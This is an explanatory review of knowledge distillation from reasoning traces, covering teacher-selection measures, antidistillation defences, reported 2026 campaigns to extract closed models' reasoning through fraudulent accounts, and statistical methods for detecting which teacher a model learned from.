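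They proposed the measure as a guide to when soft distillation is worth the extra resources, and didn't use it to rank rival teachers. Matching the teacher's probabilities raised the two smallest students' scores on a set of olympiad problems by 4.3 and 2.6 points. Of two larger students, one's score didn't change and the other's fell by 1.0 point. But training updated all the weights of the smaller students and only a small set of added weights in the larger ones, so student size may not fully explain the difference.

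A developer could still use prefix recovery to compare teachers by running it on the same problems for each. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher's reasoning helped the student. The student may be able to solve the problem unaided, which a run with no prefix would reveal. Or the trace may state the answer in its first quarter, so the student only has to copy it. The answer-first rate used by Lee and colleagues would detect the second case.

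### Choosing single traces

When several teachers have written traces for the same problems, a developer can choose the best trace for each problem. GRAPE does this, and Yang's ratio can be used the same way. Using the ratio to choose among 33 candidates per problem gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 53.2, compared with 45.7 when traces were chosen at random. Four of the five students did better with this method than with any single teacher.

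Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, estimate how quickly the student's loss would fall if it trained on a trace:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \pi_t - \delta_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}_t}$$

At each position, $\pi_t$ is the list of the student's probabilities for every token, and $\delta_t$ is a list with 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for the rest. The final LARK score combines this estimate with the trace's average loss, so traces the student already predicts well tend to score low.

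Suppose the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1 and a single wrong token 0.9. The squared distance is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over 90 tokens, the distance is about 0.82. LARK rates the first case as the better training signal because the student is making one definite mistake that training can correct. Yang's ratio favors the spread-out case, where the teacher's token has the same surprisal but ranks first instead of second.

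Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.0 when trained on traces chosen by LARK, 50.9 with Yang's ratio, 48.4 with random traces and 46.4 with GRAPE. They counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and they trained one student per method.

### Familiar traces or unfamiliar ones

These methods differ in whether they favor traces that are familiar to the student. GRAPE selects traces to which the student assigns high probability, while LARK selects those to which it assigns low probability. Liu and colleagues' selection by teacher sentences does much the same as LARK. Yang's ratio is meant to balance familiarity and unfamiliarity.

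The best evidence for choosing familiar traces comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*. In their method, the teacher writes several versions of the next 4,000 tokens and continues from the one that is least surprising according to the student's probabilities. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the resulting traces averaged 34.9 on five maths tests, compared with 29.0 after ordinary distillation from the same teacher. Choosing the least surprising version also generally worked better than choosing the most surprising one or a random one.

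Some of the disagreement is about basic facts. Three of the studies trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on maths traces from some of the same teachers.

| Teacher | Yang and colleagues, average of four tests | Yu and colleagues, AMC | Jin and colleagues, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.0 | above 65 | 43.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.7 | above 65 | 14.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 35.2 | above 65 | 37.3 |
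| Nemotron-Super | 48.3 | below 55 | not tested |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6 | below 55 | not tested |

The columns use different tests, so only the rankings can be compared across them. QwQ-32B does well in every column. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the best teachers in Yu's experiment and one of the worst in the other two. GPT-OSS and Phi-4 score high on LARK, while GPT-OSS-20B scores poorly on Yang's ratio, so each measure fits the results of its own study.

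The way Yu and colleagues count correct answers may explain part of this, since five varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one than five similar attempts. Trace length may explain more of it. When they chose the longest trace for every problem, the student scored 41.5, compared with 48.4 for random traces. In Yang's experiments, the same student did about as well with the longest traces as with random ones. Something in Yu's set-up, perhaps a token limit, seems to have penalised long reasoning, which would make teachers with shorter traces look better.

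The size of the student could also matter. He's student had 1.5 billion parameters, while the students that gained from more teacher sentences had 4 to 8 billion. Both studies compared traces from a single teacher, so differences between teachers can't account for the conflict. Yang's data offer some support for an effect of student size. Average surprisal correlated much more strongly with the results for the 3-billion-parameter student (0.70) than for the 14-billion-parameter one (0.24). But choosing the least surprising trace for each problem raised the smaller student's score by only one point over a random choice.

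Surprisal can't separate unusual steps from unusual phrasing, and neither can the count of teacher sentences. Experiments with student-style traces suggest that familiar phrasing helps, but reasoning loss failed in Jin's experiment, which suggests that unfamiliar steps can be valuable.

To settle this, researchers could take one pool of correct traces and produce four versions of each, combining familiar or unfamiliar steps with familiar or unfamiliar wording. They would match the versions for length, train students of several sizes on each, and report average accuracy, the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts, and the share of unfinished answers. If unfamiliar steps in familiar wording worked best at every size, both camps would be partly right, one about the steps and the other about the wording. If the best version changed with the student's size, developers would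 need to choose a screening measure that suits the student.

### A screening sequence for three candidate teachers

Suppose a developer wants a 7-billion-parameter student to solve university physics problems, and has 3,000 problems with known answers. Teacher A is a large open model from another company. Teacher B is a smaller open model built on the same base model as the student. Teacher C is a closed model that shows only summaries of its reasoning. The figures below are invented.

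The developer sets aside 500 problems for testing and first measures the untrained student and the teachers on them, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The student scores 38%, and the teachers score 81%, 70% and 84%. Each teacher beats the student by more than 30 points, the threshold that *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* used to find tasks where distillation helps. Some evidence supports this threshold, since training didn't reliably help on three tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points. But the evidence comes mainly from BIG-Bench Hard, and the threshold may be different in physics.

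The developer then considers licence and origin. Teacher C's terms forbid using its output to train other models, so the developer drops it despite its top score. This decision rests on a legal judgement, not on experimental evidence. Teacher B shares a base model with the student, which counts slightly in its favour, but the evidence for this comes from on-policy distillation, and applying it to written traces is an extrapolation. The shared base model is also a reason to test B for unwanted habits.

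The developer then has the teachers write their traces from prompts that contain only the question, and stores the prompt, model version and sampling settings with every trace. The evidence for leaving the answer out of the prompt is Lee's matched experiment, which is better controlled than any of the work on choosing teachers. Keeping records is a matter of judgement, but without them nobody can later check where a trace came from.

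Both remaining teachers now write traces for 200 of the training problems. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio is 3.4 for A and 2.9 for B, which favours B. This difference is large compared with those among Yang's teachers, whereas a difference of 0.05 would be too small to act on. The developer also computes the restatement loss, which favours A. There is no tested way to combine the two measures, so the developer keeps both teachers. The ratio has better evidence behind it, but almost all of that evidence concerns maths.

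For the pilot, each teacher generates traces for 1,000 problems. The developer keeps every correct trace, because part of a strong teacher's value is that it solves more problems. The developer then trains one student on teacher A's traces, one on teacher B's, and a third on the original student's correct traces, which shows what fine-tuning does without a teacher.

| Student | Score on 500 test problems |
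|---|---|
| Untrained | 38% |
| Trained on its own traces | 39% |
| Trained on A's traces | 44% |
| Trained on B's traces | 49% |

With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. B's lead over the untrained student is convincing, but its 5-point lead over A could be chance. The developer therefore repeats both runs with a different random seed before choosing. The developer also counts unfinished answers and tests the students on subjects outside physics, since distillation can damage abilities that the main test doesn't cover.

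There is strong evidence for including the untrained student, because so many students in these studies got worse. The size of the pilot is a guess, since nobody has established how often the better teacher at 1,000 traces is still better at 100,000. Qiu and Agarwal found a case in self-distillation where an early lead reversed. If neither student had clearly beaten 38%, the developer should have kept the original model, however good the traces looked.

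## Evidence of where released models' training data came from

In the screening example, teacher C showed only summaries of its reasoning, which is normal for closed models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full chain of thought or replace it with a shorter summary (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, *The Distillation Game*, 2026). A developer who trains on a closed model's output may therefore never see the teacher's reasoning, and outsiders trying to work out what a released model was trained on have even less information.

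### What the buyer of a closed model receives

DeepSeek-R1 shows its full reasoning, so its outputs give a rough idea of how much text can be hidden when a model shows only its final answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* reports that, on one set of hard problems, R1's outputs averaged 5,086 words and its final answers averaged 284, less than 6% of the text.

Providers withhold reasoning largely to stop competitors from training on it. OpenAI calls the withheld text "protected reasoning" in its 30 September 2026 post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and warns that this text can reveal information left out of the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

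Summaries only partly protect the provider, since students still gained some ability when Allouah and colleagues trained them on summaries from commercial models. Summaries can also mislead readers, because summarising can introduce errors and obscure important steps, as Hartman and colleagues point out. A student trained on a summary is two steps removed from how the teacher reached its answer, since even the hidden trace may have been a rationalisation.

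### Traces altered so that they teach less

A provider could instead show a full trace but change its wording so that students learn less from it. Researchers call this antidistillation.

Allouah and colleagues treat it as a game. The provider tries to make its output less useful for training while changing it as little as possible, and the student concentrates on whatever useful text remains. Their defence, Product-of-Experts, blends the teacher's probabilities for the next token $w$ with those of a small model that stands in for the student. In simplified form:

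$$p_{\text{released}}(w) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(w)^{1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{small}}(w)^{\lambda}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the blended probabilities are 0.29 and 0.71. The teacher's preferred word loses about half its probability because the small model would rarely have chosen it. For the same reason, a student would have learned a lot from that word.

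On GSM8K, generating traces with this defence takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest earlier defence. Users also get traces closer to what a weaker model would write, although a model acting as judge rated them above those from the earlier defence.

Altering traces affects students less than it first seemed to. Researchers had tested earlier defences on students that gave every trace equal weight. But some altered traces are useless, including one that just repeats the word "raiding", and a student can learn to discount them. On GSM8K and MATH, students that focused on the more useful traces scored roughly 50% higher in relative terms (for example, 30% instead of 20%). Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

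Hartman and colleagues wanted a defence that is harder to notice. Earlier methods left fragments such as "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" in the text, which annoy users and let a competitor identify which traces to discard. The new method, TARS, uses the attention scores described earlier to find the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace. It then deletes some of them, starting with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work.

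The deletions happen after the teacher has finished, so the final answer doesn't change, and finding the sentences takes one extra pass over each trace. In tests with two teachers and four students, the edited traces consistently made distillation less effective. This fits Kim's and Kaur's evidence that students do worse when their teachers express less doubt.

A trace without corrections such as "Wait, I made a mistake" is easy to read, but it makes the model look more certain to users than it was.

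No provider appears to have announced that it uses either method. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said it was developing ways to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. US security agencies have recommended that providers change their responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A customer who sees only the altered text has nothing to compare it with, so a developer who thinks a dataset contains a closed model's reasoning may instead have a summary, an edited trace or a reconstruction.

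### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In a post published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had linked the accounts to the laboratories with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check the attribution without the underlying records.

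According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. If so, DeepSeek was collecting answer-conditioned traces, the kind that harmed Lee's student models. Claude would have written the traces, but they would not be the reasoning that produced its answers.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and CyberScoop reports 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. In September, Anthropic named seven laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same period and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks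 of July. Anthropic also alleged that both companies had sent their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

For comparison, DeepSeek's students learned from about 800,000 examples. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, and that Alibaba had used it to build training infrastructure and research model design. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes most distillation as fairly harmless processing of existing data, and calls the effect of the campaigns alleged in February very mixed. It adds that nobody knows how much other use of American models went untracked, so the counts could understate a laboratory's dependence on them as easily as exaggerate it.

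OpenAI's claim is narrower. It reported a coordinated campaign to extract protected reasoning that began in early July, and linked a core group behind it to Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and more than 15,000 users with similar prompts in all. OpenAI was unsure whether all these users belonged to one group.

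OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that the company did not say how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

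The dates also limit how much the campaign could have contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign's two busiest days, so reasoning collected on those days could have been used to train a later model but not the original K3. Only the smaller number of requests in early July came before the release, and that would have been very late to add training data.

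In September, three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which mentions only one distillation case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. That case may have involved a different company, since Infobae describes Zhipu trying to distill Fable, then giving up and turning to an older model. The agencies may have had other sources, and Anthropic's report covers only selected cases, but it's unclear from the public record which account is right.

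### Replies and the defence of distillation

Moonshot denied in July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's September allegations. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. The Chinese government has also argued that American firms do similar things.

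Nearly everyone involved accepts distillation as ordinary practice. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about training on another company's outputs without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their outputs to train competing models, but breaking a service agreement is not necessarily illegal. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither Chinese nor US law clearly defines distillation.

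Some American companies worry more about how policymakers will respond to the copying than about the copying itself. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. The signatories favoured specific legal and commercial remedies over sweeping restrictions. In August, according to The Indian Express, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warned that restricting distillation would put the United States at a disadvantage.

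These companies have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open-model developers use, and Meta releases open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. These interests don't show whether a particular laboratory trained on particular text, and a firm can defend distillation in general while truthfully denying a specific allegation.

### Developers who name their sources

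Some developers simply say whose output they used. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, as reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Several describe the use of American models in detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
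- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to do the same job.

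This is much better evidence than an accusation, because the people who trained the models described their own data. It also shows how loosely people can use the phrase "distilled from o1". OpenAI doesn't release o1's original reasoning, so those 5,000 answers could contain only what o1 showed its users. Another model then translated them.

The documents don't establish how much outputs from American models contributed to China's best models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A paper about one Qwen experiment doesn't provide enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

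### Kimi K3's resemblance to closed models

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk used 90 questions to compare open models with the hidden reasoning of closed ones. When given the opening words of a closed model's reasoning, Kimi K3 sometimes continued in strikingly similar language. The Indian Express reports similarities to Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

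The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could have learned the phrasing from a public dataset, or from another model that had trained on Claude's output. K3 also resembles two closed models from rival companies, which makes the result harder to interpret. It may have learned from both, or the closed models may resemble each other.

The comparison models, Inkling (an open model from Thinking Machines) and a model from DeepSeek, did not resemble Claude Opus in the same way, so not every capable reasoning model shows this likeness. That doesn't rule out DeepSeek having used Claude, because a company could use Claude's answers, or have Claude grade its model's work, without the model picking up the style of Claude's hidden reasoning.

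### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A more systematic test is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, published in July 2026, measures how much better the later version has become at predicting each candidate teacher's text. The score for a candidate is

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{later}}$$

where each $\ell$ is a model's average loss on the candidate's text. The invented figures below show why the earlier version matters.

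| Candidate teacher | Earlier version's loss | Later version's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

A is the most likely teacher because the loss on A's text fell the most between the earlier and later versions. The later version predicts B's text best, but B's text was already easy to predict. This test is meant to identify an unknown teacher, while the sentence-tracing method starts with a known one.

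The researchers trained 19 students from three known teachers. For each student, the test identified the right teacher from four candidates. The later version's loss alone never identified students of GPT-OSS-120B. In one experiment, the true teacher ranked first after the student had trained on just 32 examples.

Choosing the best match from a list of candidates is easier than deciding whether the true teacher is on the list. To decide that, the method tests whether the gap between the top two scores exceeds a threshold. The gap in the table is 0.20. The researchers ran 76 checks and removed the true teacher from the candidates in half of them.

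The method was right 82.9% of the time when the researchers set its threshold using other students of the same teachers. Accuracy fell to 60.5% when they set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%. In this harder version, a stricter form of the test still named the wrong teacher for four of GPT-OSS-120B's six students when GPT-OSS-120B was missing from the list.

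The lower figure is probably closer to what an investigator would get with a closed model, because few closed models have students whose training is known. Hidden reasoning is an even bigger obstacle. The test recognised all seven of R1's students from R1's full traces, but none from its final answers alone. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also disguise the source, and in one experiment they cut accuracy from 100% to 50%.

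The method's results for models with unknown teachers are interesting but hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The leading candidates for R1 itself were OpenAI's o1 and an earlier preview of QwQ, and those for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were R1 and the QwQ preview. The researchers treat these results as preliminary. For GPT-OSS, they used GPT-2 XL, a far older model, because they had no suitable earlier version.

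The researchers also tested for o1 and o3's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. Students they had trained on o1's output scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while R1 scored 0.937. R1's score is more than ten times as high as those of known students, so it probably reflects something besides o1's influence, such as the choice of an old DeepSeek model for comparison.

### How much each kind of evidence can establish

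Training records are the best evidence, followed by account logs, then statistical tests, with resemblance last.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which texts the developer used and where it got them | Who originally wrote text that came from someone else |
| Account logs | Which outputs an account requested | Who controlled the account, and whether anyone trained on the outputs |
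| Statistical tests | Whose text the model has become better at predicting | Whether the influence was direct, and whether the real teacher was on the list |
| Resemblance | That two models write alike | Why they do |

This order assumes that the records are complete and honest. A detailed log is better evidence than a vague training report. Logs also deserve more weight when outsiders can inspect them, but at present the public mostly has the providers' descriptions of their logs. The October 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra are weaker still because they rest largely on anonymous sources (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

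Second-hand data weakens the last two kinds of evidence most. Suppose one company trains an open model on a closed model's output, and a second company, which has never had an account with the closed model's provider, trains on traces from that open model. Some of the closed model's phrasing may survive both rounds of training, so a statistical test or a comparison of wording could point to the closed model. The second company could truthfully deny having used it. The second company's model could also have picked up some of the closed model's habits without the company knowing, even from correct and harmless text.

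Mixed data can also cause the test to miss a teacher. If a student learned equally from two teachers, its loss could fall by about the same amount on both teachers' text. The gap between the top two scores would then be close to zero, and the test would detect no distillation. The researchers designed their method for a single teacher at the last stage of training, and they leave the case of several teachers to future work.

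Rewriting combines both problems. If one model writes a trace and another paraphrases it, the test might identify either model, a mixture of the two, or neither. For example, o1 wrote Shanghai Jiao Tong's dataset and GPT-4o mini translated it, but this is known only because the researchers disclosed it.

A match between a provider's logs and a developer's training files would be far more convincing. If long passages from logged responses appeared word for word in the files, there would be little doubt that the provider's model generated them, although the developer might have got them from a third party. This comparison needs records from both sides, and neither side appears to have made its records public in the disputes over Claude, GPT and Kimi.
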